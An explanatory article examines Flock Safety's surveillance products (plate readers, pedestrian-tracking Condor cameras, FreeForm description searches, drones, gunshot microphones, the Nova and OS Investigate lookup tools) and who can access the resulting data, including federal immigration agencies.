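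The sighting was a reasonable lead, because a car averaging 90 miles an hour could have covered the three miles in time and the Durango that hit the others was speeding. But a 911 caller had described a maroon Durango with a plate beginning 458. Isaacs's plate was RJVN10, according to AskFlagler. Investigators had also found maroon paint on the car the Durango struck, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Comparing the photograph of Isaacs's car with the 911 call would have shown that neither the colour nor the plate matched, but her arrest report didn't mention the call.

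After the arrest, prosecutors noticed discrepancies and asked a specialist Highway Patrol team to review the case. The team concluded that witnesses could easily have mistaken maroon for black on a dark stretch of road, according to ClickOrlando's *Wrong woman jailed in deadly I-4 hit-and-run* (2026). It also found no crash damage on Isaacs's car, although troopers had cited damage as evidence against her. Prosecutors dropped the case in May and charged another woman, Alisa Montalvo, who owned a maroon Durango with the plate 4589XQ.

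Isaacs has sued the Highway Patrol and its troopers in federal court, alleging that they lied under oath about scratches on her car, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida woman wrongly arrested in deadly I-4 crash sues FHP troopers*. The agency has declined to comment. In September 2026 she told a Senate subcommittee that the camera technology was "dangerous", according to WFTV's *Lindsey Isaacs calls license plate readers dangerous at Senate subcommittee* (2026). But nobody has shown that a camera misread anything in her case. Troopers used the cameras to find a suspect within hours, then left out the evidence that pointed to someone else.

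San Diego police made a similar mistake in 2025 without using a plate number. They were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking, and a search by the car's visible traits turned up a different one, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one of them spent nearly a month in jail, according to the Institute for Justice.

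## How Flock's cameras find and follow people on foot

Flock's customers can search for a person by description, much as San Diego police searched for the red Alfa Romeo. They can also lease a camera that turns to follow whoever walks past. Flock says its cameras are about vehicles, but that claim is narrower than it sounds.

### What Flock claims

Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (22 May 2026) says that Flock cameras "focus on vehicles, not people" and are "not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals". The article defines a Flock camera as a licence plate reader, so these claims don't cover the company's Condor video cameras, and anyone who took "Flock cameras" to mean all of the company's cameras would be misled. Flock has about one Condor for every nine plate readers.

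A more recent, clearer Flock Safety page lists things that the plate readers in particular don't do, including identifying who is inside a vehicle and "continuously" tracking people or vehicles.

Flock may not have used the blunter phrase "we don't track people" itself. KWQC's *Flock says its cameras don't track people. Its training videos say otherwise* (2026) paraphrased the company that way, and Durden's headline then put the words in quotation marks. But BGR quotes Flock as saying that its systems "cannot" be used to "track people or vehicles over time", which is nearly as strong a claim.

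An undated description of Flock's plate readers on the City of Bloomington, Illinois, website says that Flock "will never include facial recognition or footage of passerby or pedestrians". Flock still says it doesn't use face recognition, but it now sells cameras that film pedestrians.

### Four tasks that people call tracking

| Task | What the software works out | Where Flock stands |
|---|---|---|
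| Person detection | Whether a picture contains a person, and where | Condor does this |
| Tracking within one camera | Which person in this frame was also in the last one | Condor does this |
| Matching across cameras | Whether two cameras recorded the same person | Officers can attempt it with FreeForm |
| Face recognition | Whose face it is, by comparison with pictures of known people | Flock says it doesn't do this |

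### How a Condor follows somebody

Condor follows people and vehicles automatically using a feature called Guardian Mode. According to Flock Safety's *New AI Video Analytics Features* (2024), the feature finds them, zooms in and records them in high resolution around the clock, without an operator.

Flock's announcement doesn't explain the algorithm, but cameras of this type generally work in similar ways. Sunell, another camera maker, describes one that recognises a target entering its view, then turns and zooms to keep it centred.

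Typically, a neural network trained on pictures of people draws a box around each person in a frame. The software then links each box to one in the previous frame, usually the nearest box of similar size and appearance. To follow one person, it measures how far their box is from the centre of the frame and turns the camera to re-centre it. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, the camera must turn about 16 degrees to centre a person who is 480 pixels to the right. Somebody walking across the view 30 metres away moves by less than three degrees a second, so the camera can easily keep up.

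The software can do all of this without identifying the person. It can lose someone who walks behind a lorry, or switch to the wrong person when two people in similar clothes cross paths.

When a camera zooms in on one person, it stops recording everyone else. To solve this, Flock sells a model with two lenses, one that keeps the wide view and one that zooms in on the suspect, according to Flock Safety's *Stop Choosing Between Coverage and Clarity*. The camera runs on solar power and a mobile connection, and Flock recommends it for trails and parks, where there are few cars.

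Condor owners can also set People Detection Alerts, which send a text, email or app notification when somebody enters a restricted area at the wrong time. On a building site at night, this is much like a burglar alarm. Guardian Mode is more intrusive because it also zooms in on people who aren't trespassing.

404 Media saw this happen in December 2025 on the Condor feeds that Flock had left open to the internet. One camera zoomed in on a woman walking her dog on a bike path near Atlanta, and another followed a man through a Macy's car park in Bakersfield, California. InvestigateTV tested the feature directly in June 2026, as Keefe reported in *Flock Safety claims cameras don't track people*. A Condor on a trail in Georgia kept following the reporter when he changed direction, according to Guessing Headlights' *Investigators Say Flock’s Own Training Videos Contradicts Its Claim*.

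Flock's website has said that Condor "detects and tracks people", according to BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras*. But in its Guardian Mode announcement, Flock ends the entry headed "Follow Movements Automatically" by saying that the system captures "fixed points in time, not continuous tracking". That describes a plate reader reasonably well, but not a video camera that turns to keep somebody in view. Flock last updated the announcement on 26 June 2026, eleven days after KWQC's summary of the investigation, so it may have added the disclaimer after introducing the feature.

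### Querying for a person by description

FreeForm initially searched for vehicles. In June 2025, Flock Safety (2025) announced that officers could also use it to search video for people, using descriptions such as "man in blue hoodie with backpack". They could also set a standing alert for a description, such as "person in orange vest". That alert would presumably go off whenever a camera recorded a road crew, so alerts are probably only useful for more unusual descriptions.

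FreeForm works with video systems from other companies, including Genetec and Milestone, as well as with Condors. Officers can also query cameras belonging to businesses, campuses and neighbouring properties if the owners share them, according to Flock Safety's product page.

In July 2026, 404 Media reported that police had used the feature to run at least hundreds of queries for people, including "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard". Some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Queries for people usually covered fewer cameras than queries for vehicles, but some covered many hundreds. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* gives more examples from the same data, including "male with tattoos" and one that began "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair".

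The records show what officers typed, so they are good evidence that officers were looking for people. They are weaker evidence of abuse, since witnesses routinely mention race, sex and clothing, and the query about the woman in the grey shirt reads like a witness's description. Searching for signs of political affiliation is more worrying. A query for a slogan on a shirt could help police find a robber, but it could also pick out people at a protest.

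Police have also searched for people by behavior. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. Loitering is a much vaguer ground for suspicion than matching a witness's description of a robber.

### What FreeForm refuses to look for

Flock moderates FreeForm queries under rules its communications chief explained in April 2026 (Thomas 2026, *Understanding Flock’s Testing and Development Program*). Slurs, sexual innuendo and people's names return no results. A query that touches on free speech, religion or assembly brings up a warning, and if the officer goes ahead, the system sends the query to a superior for review.

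The article contradicts itself on this last rule, saying first that officers can proceed after the warning and later that queries such as "Star of David" or "Japanese flag" should return nothing. In a demonstration in Dunwoody, Georgia, the software blocked "Star of David" and allowed "cowboy hat". One demonstration is weak evidence that the filter works in general, because officers could describe a religious or political symbol in many ways without naming it.

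The published rules also allow searches that describe people by race, although they block racial slurs. The political queries that 404 Media found may predate the rules, or the filter may have missed them or allowed them after a warning.

Flock needs such a filter because officers can type anything into FreeForm, so it has to recognise sensitive requests and stop them. With its list of filters, Flock could leave sensitive traits off. In an earlier statement of principles, its chief executive wrote that customers could filter for the presence of a bumper sticker but not for its type, "like a political party or a house of worship".

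### Do the plate readers see people too?

Flock says officers can't use its licence plate reader (LPR) cameras to search for people. "LPR cameras never allow People FreeForm," Thomas wrote.

Flock's plate readers also detect people. Hackers took a Flock camera down from a roadside and copied its storage, and 404 Media and WIRED examined the contents. According to *Flock cameras are tracking people as well as cars* (Arntz, 2026), the camera's software detected people as well as vehicles, bicycles and plates. Flock said it couldn't assess the hackers' claims without more detail.

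Benn Jordan also says the readers store pictures of people. "I've accessed the footage and found pictures of myself," he said in *Creepy Reality Behind the License Plate Cameras in Your Town*. This is expected, since a camera pointed at a road will sometimes photograph people crossing it.

Both findings are consistent with Flock's statement about queries, because software can detect pedestrians without letting officers search for them. Detecting them can have an innocent purpose, such as to avoid mistaking a cyclist for a motorcycle. But the findings suggest that the limit on queries is a software choice that Flock could change without replacing the cameras.

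In June 2025, Flock Safety announced that every existing plate reader could soon become "video-enabled" through a free, optional software update. It didn't say whether officers could then use those cameras to look for people, but Thomas's later statement suggests that the ban on doing so would still apply. Customers who want to look for people can add a separate video camera to an existing plate reader for $500 a year plus installation.

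Police and residents may not know everything their town's Flock cameras can do. Kenneth Fitzgerald, the police chief in Bellingham, had told the public that the town's Flock system was "a license plate reader only", then learned during a criminal investigation that FreeForm was available on it, according to The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026). FreeForm also works on vehicles, so its availability doesn't show that Bellingham's police were looking for people.

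### From one camera to the next

A Condor can follow someone only while they are in view. After that, a person or software has to recognise them on another camera. 404 Media's reporters did this by eye in Brookhaven, Georgia. An exposed Condor there zoomed in on a man rollerblading down a bike path and tracked him as he passed. Minutes later he appeared on a second exposed camera further along. The picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone.

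Software can match people across cameras with the same vector method it uses for vehicles, comparing build, clothes and bags instead of paintwork and stickers. This works best over minutes or hours, because people change their clothes. As with vehicles, it is unclear whether Flock matches people across cameras automatically.

An officer using FreeForm may be able to follow a man from camera to camera by description alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 200 passers-by fits "man in blue hoodie with backpack". If a city's cameras record 20,000 people in a day, about 100 of them will fit, too many to identify one man. But suppose he leaves one camera's view heading towards another, and 60 other people pass the second camera in the next ten minutes. On average, only 0.3 of them will fit, so a man who does fit is probably the right one. The officer can then repeat the query at the next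 camera.

Searching hundreds of cameras is much less reliable because it will find many strangers in similar clothes. Following somebody this way therefore works best where cameras are close together and the officer knows roughly where the person was last seen.

### How this differs from face recognition

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a vector and compares it with the vectors of known faces, such as those in police booking photographs. If it finds a close enough match, it returns a name. It can link pictures taken years apart, while matching by clothing works only until the person changes clothes.

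Flock Safety currently says that it "does not use facial recognition technology" and advertises FreeForm as working without it. The evidence so far supports this. According to Arntz, the examination of the stolen camera found no sign of face recognition in use. However, that camera was a plate reader, which is less likely to use face recognition than a Condor.

Flock's denial covers its own software, but not what others do with the pictures. Condors can automatically zoom in on people's faces, according to marketing material that 404 Media cited. A police department could run such a close-up through another company's face recognition software. Jordan used publicly available investigation tools to identify some of the people on the exposed feeds.

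### Does Flock track people?

Flock's claim is largely true if tracking people means identifying them by name. Its cameras don't match faces to names, and FreeForm rejects queries for names. Police can get a name from a license plate only by looking up the vehicle's registration.

If tracking means following a person across a scene, Condors can do it, but plate readers can't because they don't turn. Flock argued that the demonstration on the Georgia trail shouldn't count as tracking a person's movements in the broader sense, according to Guessing Headlights. Flock has a point, since one Condor can't show where somebody went after leaving its view. But a camera that turns to keep a walker in the picture is tracking that walker in the ordinary sense of the word, and Flock's own website used that word.

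The claim is weakest if tracking people includes recording the movements of a car that one person drives. Flock replies that the readers capture only separate moments, but police can combine these into a route, and Flock advertises the readers for this purpose. An IPVM analysis reposted in *The Growing Surveillance Network in the USA* quotes company material saying officers can "pinpoint the suspect’s last known location" and monitor the "vehicle movements of suspected offenders". Presenters at Flock's training sessions explained how investigators had traced travel across state lines into Kentucky. According to BGR, a police major quoted on Flock's website said officers had "tracked" suspects' vehicles "across the city".

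The police union in Washington, DC, says it learned in July 2026 that internal affairs investigators had used Flock plate data to track officers under investigation for misconduct, without telling them. The union filed a complaint and asked the department to stop. The department says it used the data appropriately, and the dispute is heading to arbitration, according to Arntz.

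## Drones, microphones and the software that combines records

A pole-mounted plate reader records a car only as it passes, and a Condor camera can follow a person on foot only while they are in view. Flock also sells drones that can follow cars and people further, microphones that send alerts about gunfire even if nobody has called it in, and software that can link a license plate to a person's name.

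### What happens when police send a drone

In a "drone as first responder" programme, police keep a drone ready in a dock and try to get it to an incident before officers arrive. Flock launched its current model, Alpha, in October 2025. In August 2026, Langley said drones were the company's fastest-growing business, according to The Next Web. In December, Flock decided to run them as a separate brand.

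A flight starts with a 911 call, a plate alert or a gunshot alert, which gives the system a location. The drone takes off within seconds, according to Flock Safety's *Flock Alpha*, and streams live video to police. It can also read plates. Everett, Washington, has a contract that includes remote piloting software, a radar unit and a dock that swaps the drone's batteries. The Alpha drone can be ready to fly again less than 90 seconds after landing, DroneLife (2025) reported. Flock Safety's buying guide, *5 Best Public Safety Drones for Law Enforcement and Emergency Teams* (2026), lists secure cloud storage among the features police should expect but gives no retention period for the video.

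It is less clear how often a person decides whether to launch. According to Flock Safety (2025), an operator of the business version clicks a button and the drone flies itself to the alert. The buying guide, however, says that Alpha's coverage of an area "activates automatically" alongside detections on the ground. If plate alerts can launch drones, a misread plate could cause a drone to follow an innocent driver, which is a concern in places like Roseville, where a high share of alerts are false. The drone could also read the plate again and spare that driver a stop at gunpoint.

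Flock Safety's Alpha drone flies at up to 60 miles an hour and covers about 50 square miles, a circle with a four-mile radius, according to the company's *Automated Air Support. Eyes on Scene in Seconds*. Flock also reports an average response time of 86 seconds, long enough for a drone at top speed to travel 1.4 miles. If calls were spread evenly over the circle, the average flight would be about 2.7 miles and take two minutes and 40 seconds at that speed. The 86-second average therefore probably comes from places where most calls are close to a dock.

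The drone carries zoom, low-light and thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder. Flock says the drone can read a plate from 2,000 feet away, whereas Flock's pole-mounted readers work at up to about 75 feet. DroneXL (2026) pointed out that Flock's pages for its wider drone platform list only 1,000 feet.

### What a drone can film, and under what rules

A drone at 400 feet can see back gardens and roofs that a camera on a pole can't, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has warned that it could also film through windows. A drone can also follow a moving car or person, and Flock advertises Alpha's "detection and tracking day or night". Flock defends its plate readers by saying that they capture only separate points in time, but that defence doesn't apply to a drone that keeps a car in view between cameras.

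Flock has also launched a drone that shops can buy to follow shoplifters after they leave the store, according to The Record's *License plate reader company Flock launches new product that detects human voices*.

The Federal Aviation Administration regulates how drones fly, including whether they may go beyond the pilot's sight, and was preparing new rules on such flights when Alpha came out. Those rules are mainly about air safety.

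The Supreme Court's main decisions on aerial surveillance are older than police drones. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the court let police look into a fenced back garden from a plane at 1,000 feet without a warrant. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it allowed the same from a helicopter at 400 feet, which is also the height in Everett's drone contract. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that pointing a thermal imager at a house to detect heat inside was a Fourth Amendment search. Police may therefore need a warrant for some uses of a thermal drone and not for others.

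Local rules can be stricter. In Berkeley, California, two city ordinances and a state law govern police drones. The state law, AB 481, requires elected officials to approve how police use such equipment. Even so, the city had evaluated its plate readers, fixed cameras and proposed drones separately, according to *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The board accepted that a single platform would probably be more convenient for police, but objected that nobody had assessed the combined system, which would let police identify a car by its plate, pull up nearby video and send a drone after it from one screen.

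### How the microphones detect and locate a gunshot

Flock launched its Raven audio sensor in 2021 and now calls it Audio Detection. Quintrell (2026) explains in *How Flock's Audio Detection Works, and the Concerns We Hear Most* that a processor in each sensor checks sound in rolling windows of about five seconds for gunshots, fireworks, car crashes and screeching tyres. If it finds a match, the system saves and encrypts a short clip, works out where the sound came from and alerts police. Otherwise the sensor discards the audio.

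Quintrell, Flock's chief product officer, says audio without a match is "never recorded", but the same article notes an exception for scheduled samples that Flock uses to improve the system. Quintrell also says neither Flock nor its customers can listen to a sensor live.

Sound takes longer to reach distant sensors, so a system can locate a shot by comparing arrival times, as EFF's *Gunshot Detection* explains. If x is the location of the shot, and sensors at s₁ and s₂ pick it up at times t₁ and t₂, then

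|x − s₂| − |x − s₁| = c(t₂ − t₁),

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. Suppose two sensors are 600 metres apart on a straight street, and the second picks up a shot 0.7 seconds after the first. The shot was then about 240 metres closer to the first sensor. If it came from somewhere on the street between them, it was 180 metres from the first sensor and 420 from the second.

If the shot could have come from anywhere, two sensors narrow its location only to a curve, and a third usually narrows it to a point. Buildings make this harder because a sensor may pick up only an echo. If that echo has travelled an extra 50 metres, the calculation will be off by that much. Flock says it combines detections from several sensors but hasn't published its exact method.

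### How accurate the microphones are

Flock has claimed 90% accuracy for Raven. In San Jose, California, city data from February 2023 showed that 50% of its alerts were confirmed gunfire and 34% were confirmed false alarms. By July, after Flock had recalibrated the sensors, the figures were 81% and 7%. The rest were unresolved. These are shares of alerts, so they don't measure how many gunshots the sensors missed.

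Those figures are over three years old, and Flock's more recent material is a poor substitute. Quintrell concedes that "no acoustic system is perfect" but gives no error rate. Flock Safety's *Audio Detection* quotes a police analyst in Albany, Georgia, who said the sensors revealed that over 30% of the city's gunfire went unreported. That is a good argument for having sensors, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

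False alarms can be dangerous because officers arrive expecting a gunman. EFF cites a case in Chicago where police responding to an alert from ShotSpotter, a competing system, shot at a child. It also cites a finding by Chicago's inspector general that fewer than 10% of ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. Some of the other alerts may have been real gunfire, since people who fire guns often leave before police arrive. The finding is also weak evidence about Flock's sensors.

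A gunshot alert can also bring up the vehicles that nearby plate readers recorded entering or leaving the area. Most of the drivers will be bystanders. At the network's average of roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day, four cameras would produce about 150 scans in ten minutes, though fewer at night. Quintrell rejects calling this a "dragnet" because a person reviews the results and decides what to do.

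### The plan to listen for screams

In October 2025, Flock began advertising a feature that would "detect sounds of human distress". The advertisement showed police receiving an alert for "screaming", but Flock changed the word to "distress" after criticism from EFF. EFF argued that the feature might break state eavesdropping laws and could send armed police to any loud argument.

Flock dropped the feature in July 2026. Quintrell describes it as a limited trial with a few customers, and says the sensors have never been able to understand speech or identify voices. That may well be true, because software can recognise a scream without understanding words. Quintrell's statement that the system is designed to recognise "specific sound events, not people" is harder to accept, because Flock had just been testing it on people's screams.

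EFF called the decision a win but noted that the microphones are still there. It compared the plan with other cases in which police bought equipment to fight the worst crimes and then found new uses for it. Flock still advertises a system that it continually trains to recognise new sounds.

The clips can also include speech from people near a gunshot or a crash, though Quintrell says this is rare. According to EFF, a California court admitted voices recorded by a gunshot detection system as evidence, while a Massachusetts court excluded such recordings under the state's wiretap law.

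### Nova and the stolen data

Police usually want to find a person, not just the vehicle that a plate identifies. In May 2025, 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* revealed that Flock was developing a tool called Nova to let police "jump from LPR to person". In leaked audio, an employee said that officers could also use it to find people linked to that person by marriage or gang affiliation. A leaked message mentioned 20 data sources that agencies could switch on or off.

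The possible sources included data that hackers had stolen from other companies, such as records from a 2021 breach of ParkMobile, a parking app whose accounts link license plates to customers. Some Flock employees objected, and one asked what would happen if somebody stole Flock's own data.

Just over a week after the first report, Flock announced that Nova would not supply data from breaches. Flock Safety's *Correcting the Record* (2025) accused the original article of relying on "dubious sources", but confirmed that Flock had considered supplying such data and that some police agencies were already using it. An executive told staff that the company had "explored it because investigators told us they wanted to do it", according to 404 Media's *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*. The original reporting about the plan was therefore sound. Flock's promise does not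 cover breached data that police obtain elsewhere.

Flock said it would supply plate sightings, public records and open-source intelligence, which is information from publicly available sources such as websites. Police can connect their own case files, emergency call logs and jail records, and those of other agencies that agree to share. According to Flock, an officer types in a name, phone number or plate, and Nova shows what is connected to it. Nova mostly sends the query to each database and combines the results, rather than keeping its own copy of everything. Officers should therefore get current records, but any errors in the source records will also appear in Nova.

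San Diego police signed a one-year contract for Nova in December 2025 without taking it through the city's surveillance review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said Nova was exempt, and that they had never used it and no longer planned to. It is unclear how many departments use Nova. Flock Safety's undated page *The Future of Public Safety Technology is Almost Here* invites police to join a waitlist, and the product menu the company published in December 2026 doesn't include Nova.

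### OS Investigate and the leaked prompts

OS Investigate, the tool for finding patterns of movement, goes further than Nova because police can start without a suspect. Flock first called it Nightshift. WIRED reconstructed it in August 2026 from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The files included 69 ready-made prompts, which officers can edit, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. The Next Web reported that 14 of the prompts WIRED examined need only a place, a time period and a type of behaviour. The tool filters out buses, articulated lorries, trailers and company vans, so the results are mostly private cars.

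The tool can draw on case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. It also offers a "workup", which Flock describes as a "one-command background check". A workup can list a person's name, date of birth, vehicles, police records, contact details, relatives and online accounts. In response to one prompt, the tool finds people arrested more than twice in two years, maps their homes and runs a workup on three of them. The people it finds may not have been convicted, and the prompt doesn't require any new crime.

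Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, told WIRED that officers could use the tool to go fishing for crimes, and that the wording of a prompt could lead the AI towards finding them. Such a search could flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 5% of a city's 100,000 cars visit three or more shops in three days, and 20 of those 5,000 cars belong to shoplifters. A query for that pattern would return all 5,000 cars, of which 1 in 250 belongs to a shoplifter. Officers could narrow the list by adding the dates and places of actual thefts, but that would be an ordinary investigation.

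The leaked code shows what Flock had built into the interface, but not the AI model's underlying instructions or any checks on Flock's servers. The form asks officers for a reason and apparently accepts one of any length, though the servers might reject some reasons. Flock didn't dispute the features WIRED described. It said OS Investigate was separate from its plate readers and was meant to help investigators use information "their agencies already have access to".

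Flock's December product menu doesn't list OS Investigate either, so there is no sign yet that the tool has moved beyond the small trial Flock described in August.

### From a sighting to a named person

Suppose a plate reader records the same white pickup with the ladder rack near a shop at 9:10 one evening, shortly before a burglary there. In this invented example, a detective enters the plate into a tool that combines records. The registration gives the owner's name, Mark Ellis, and his address. Police files show that Ellis once reported a break-in and that his brother was once arrested for burglary. A commercial database adds the brother's phone number and address, and a second plate search shows that the brother's car was two streets from the shop that week.

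Within minutes the detective has the names of two men and an apparent connection between them. But Ellis had lent the truck to a colleague, and his brother works nearby. The records contain nothing false, but the original sighting didn't show who was driving, and each later lookup made the wrong explanation seem more convincing.

Police could already do each of these lookups separately, and a tool that makes them faster will also help catch burglars. Flock argues that a single system improves accountability too, because Nova permanently logs everything an officer does in it. But a tool that automatically lists relatives brings the brother into the case from the start, while a detective working by hand would have needed a reason to look into him.

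Combining records may also weaken the limits on how long police keep sightings. Flock Safety says that Nova automatically builds case files from emergency calls, plate alerts and video. Once a sighting is in a case file, police could still have it long after the original is deleted.

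## Who can see the data: police, private customers, federal agencies and company staff

A town that leases Flock cameras can keep the records to itself or let thousands of police departments elsewhere search them. Flock presents this choice as an important protection for drivers. But some towns have shared their records more widely than they realised, and some police departments have gained access without leasing a camera.

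### Who owns a sighting

Flock says its customers own and control their data. Under its contracts, the police department or business that leases a camera owns the sightings, while Flock owns the camera, stores the sightings and runs the software.

Owning the data lets a customer decide who else may query it, but doesn't necessarily stop Flock from using it. In February 2026, a council member in Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, raised concerns about Flock training its AI on customer data, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026). The city later negotiated a ban on using its data for training, as the campaign site Ban the Cams reported in *Dunwoody City Council approves twice-delayed Flock contract* (2026).

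In Sheboygan, Wisconsin, a Flock sales representative offered to sell the city's engineering department five years of traffic data. If the offer was for past traffic, the data presumably came from vehicle counts that Flock keeps separately, because sightings of individual vehicles usually expire within 30 days. Those counts may not include plates. But a city that believes it owns everything its cameras produce might not expect Flock to offer to sell it traffic data.

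### The sharing settings

A police department can open its sightings to others in several ways:

- Own agency only: nobody outside the department can query them.
- One-to-one: a particular agency gets access once the department agrees.
- Statewide: participating agencies in the same state get access.
- National network: participating agencies across the country can query one another's sightings.

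The national network saves a lot of paperwork. Linking 1,000 agencies in pairs would take 499,500 agreements, whereas each agency can join the network by changing one setting. The network also helps police when a stolen car crosses a state line. The drawback is that a department no longer decides which agencies it trusts.

Some local governments shared camera data more widely than they knew. Lynnwood, Washington, switched on 25 cameras on 29 June 2025, and its police soon learned that a nationwide feature enabled by Flock gave outsiders more access than the department had authorised. The department had the feature disabled on 8 July, according to local reporting quoted by Techdirt. The police chief objected to the setting but still called the cameras an "invaluable investigative tool".

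### How a query crosses a state line

Suppose a detective in Illinois is looking for the white pickup with the ladder rack, which has driven through a small town in Indiana. Both police departments belong to the national network. When the detective includes other agencies' shared cameras in the search, the results show every sighting those agencies' settings allow.

Nobody in the Indiana town has to approve the query, because its police agreed to such searches when they joined the network. The query appears in the town's audit log, but the detective may have the pictures long before anyone there reads the entry.

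Police queries can cover thousands of cameras. In June 2025, the sheriff's office in Lake County, Illinois, ran three queries for a dark pickup that covered 14,467 plate readers in 1,233 networks, according to an EFF analysis that Techdirt republished. The reason the office entered combined an ethnic slur for Romani people with the word "scam". EFF found hundreds of queries with similar wording from more than 80 agencies. It found no sign that any of the departments whose cameras were searched had objected.

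That is less surprising given how many log entries a shared camera can generate. If 1,000 agencies each ran ten queries a day across the whole network, every member's log would grow by 10,000 entries a day. A small police department couldn't read them all, so it has to trust officers at other agencies.

### Homeowner associations, shops and Ring

Flock's early customers were mainly homeowner associations and gated communities. An undated company profile on the Governors Highway Safety Association's website lists 1,000 businesses among Flock's customers.

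A homeowner association can look up vehicles that its own cameras recorded. It can't use a plate to get the driver's name, because federal law restricts access to registration records. But neighbours often know whose car is whose, so on an estate with one entrance, whoever manages the camera can work out when a neighbour left and came home, and who visited in between.

Private customers can give police continuing access to their cameras or share pictures only after a particular crime. In October 2025 slides for Houston's city council, Flock promoted "Public Private Collaboration" with businesses, neighbourhoods and local water districts. 404 Media reported in August 2025 that the hardware chains Home Depot and Lowe's were sharing data from hundreds of cameras with police.

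Private sharing can undercut a city council's vote against plate readers. If a shopping centre by the main road leases them, the city's police may still be able to find out who drove past. Unlike the council, the shopping centre is not accountable to voters, so residents have no say in whether it shares its data.

In October 2025, Flock and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, announced a planned link that would let police using Flock ask Ring owners for video relevant to an investigation. Each owner could decide whether to send it. A backlash followed Ring's Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026, which showed its cameras working together to find a lost dog. Critics pointed out that similar technology could be used to search for people, and the companies cancelled the link before it launched.

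### Local queries for immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can get Flock data without its own account, because a local officer with access can run the search and pass on the result. 404 Media first documented the practice in May 2025, using the reasons officers had entered in audit logs.

Denver's log contained over 1,400 queries connected with immigration enforcement. The true number could be higher, since an officer helping ICE can enter just "investigation" as the reason. But a query that mentions ICE may not have been about deportation, because the agency also investigates smuggling and trafficking. The log doesn't show how many of the queries led to an arrest. Adding Denver's total to those of other cities could count the same query more than once, because one query can appear in thousands of logs.

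Some federal agents have used a local officer's login instead of making a request. 404 Media reported in 2025 that a Drug Enforcement Administration agent had run immigration queries with the password of an officer in Palos Heights, Illinois. Those queries would have appeared in the log as the officer's.

The more agencies a town shares its data with, the harder it is to keep that data out of immigration enforcement. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency independently has a 1 in 100 chance of running a query for ICE in a given year. If a town shares with 50 agencies, the chance that at least one runs such a query that year is about 40%. With 1,000 agencies, the chance is nearly 100%.

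### The pilot with federal agencies

Flock also gave federal agencies direct access for a time. In August 2025 the Denver television station 9News revealed that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could query Flock's data directly. Flock then told the office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that it had run a pilot with CBP, Homeland Security Investigations, the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. CBP had run about 200 queries and Homeland Security Investigations about 175, according to a letter from Wyden to Langley that Techdirt quoted.

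Those numbers are small beside the thousands of queries that local police run, though CBP had access to over 80,000 cameras. More damagingly, Flock admitted to Wyden's office that it had inaccurately assured customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes three of the four agencies. It blamed "internal miscommunication". Langley had also wrongly said that the company had no federal contracts.

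Flock said the pilot was meant to help fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, and paused it in August 2025 because of "confusion and concerns" about its purpose. It didn't rule out federal customers. Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), a statement from that month, described changes the company was making "in order to work with federal law enforcement agencies" while respecting the values of the communities it served. Flock put its new chief legal officer, Dan Haley, in charge of making sure customers could control their sharing.

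Flock had promised Oregonians that its software would look for signs of an immigration or abortion query in officers' stated reasons for searching. Wyden objected that the check was useless if officers wrote "crime" or nothing at all, and advised local officials to remove the cameras. He is right that the check can't stop an officer who wants to hide the purpose of a query, but it could still stop one who doesn't know that another state restricts such queries. *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026) describes further checks that Flock has since announced.

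By mid-2026, Flock was stressing that ICE had no direct access to its network. The ACLU called this misleading because Flock knew that ICE could get data through local police. Langley had conceded the point in a podcast interview, but said "we can't make that our problem as a company". His argument has some force because a police department that agrees to help ICE is making its own decision. It is weaker for the national network, which lets that department use cameras belonging to towns that decided not to help.

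### What Flock told West Virginia

State lawmakers in West Virginia spent three months trying to find out who could access the data. On 9 August 2026, they questioned Kevin Kane, Flock's director of government affairs, for over an hour (Coyne, 2026, *‘Not too reassured’*). The company said then that federal agencies couldn't access data from local cameras.

The lawmakers followed up in writing, but Flock sidestepped most of their questions about security, accuracy and data sharing, according to *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions* (Culvyhouse, 2026). Four members of the House committee, which has a Republican chairman, then called the company back for hearings, according to *House Republicans summon Flock Safety to hearings in November* (News and Sentinel, 2026).

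Haley testified by video on 9 November that federal agencies were Flock customers and could receive a town's data through one-to-one sharing. His testimony contradicted what the same lawmakers had heard in August. A town would have to agree to this sharing, so federal agencies don't automatically get access to every camera.

Haley told them he was confident that Kane had answered honestly, and said the tone of their letters had puzzled him. When asked how many customers Flock had in West Virginia, he said "a relatively small number", then that he didn't know, then about 10 or 11 (McElhinny, 2026, *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again*). He also didn't know how many cameras there were, but offered to find out.

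### State laws against sharing

California law bars police from giving plate reader data to federal or out-of-state agencies, but news outlets found in 2025 that several state and local agencies there had shared it with federal agencies. In October 2025, the state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon over sharing data with police in other states. The city disputed that the law forbids this.

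Such laws are hard to enforce because a single wrong setting can cause thousands of violations before anyone notices. They also do little to stop an officer in the state who lawfully gets a sighting from passing it to a federal agent, whose involvement does not appear in the log.

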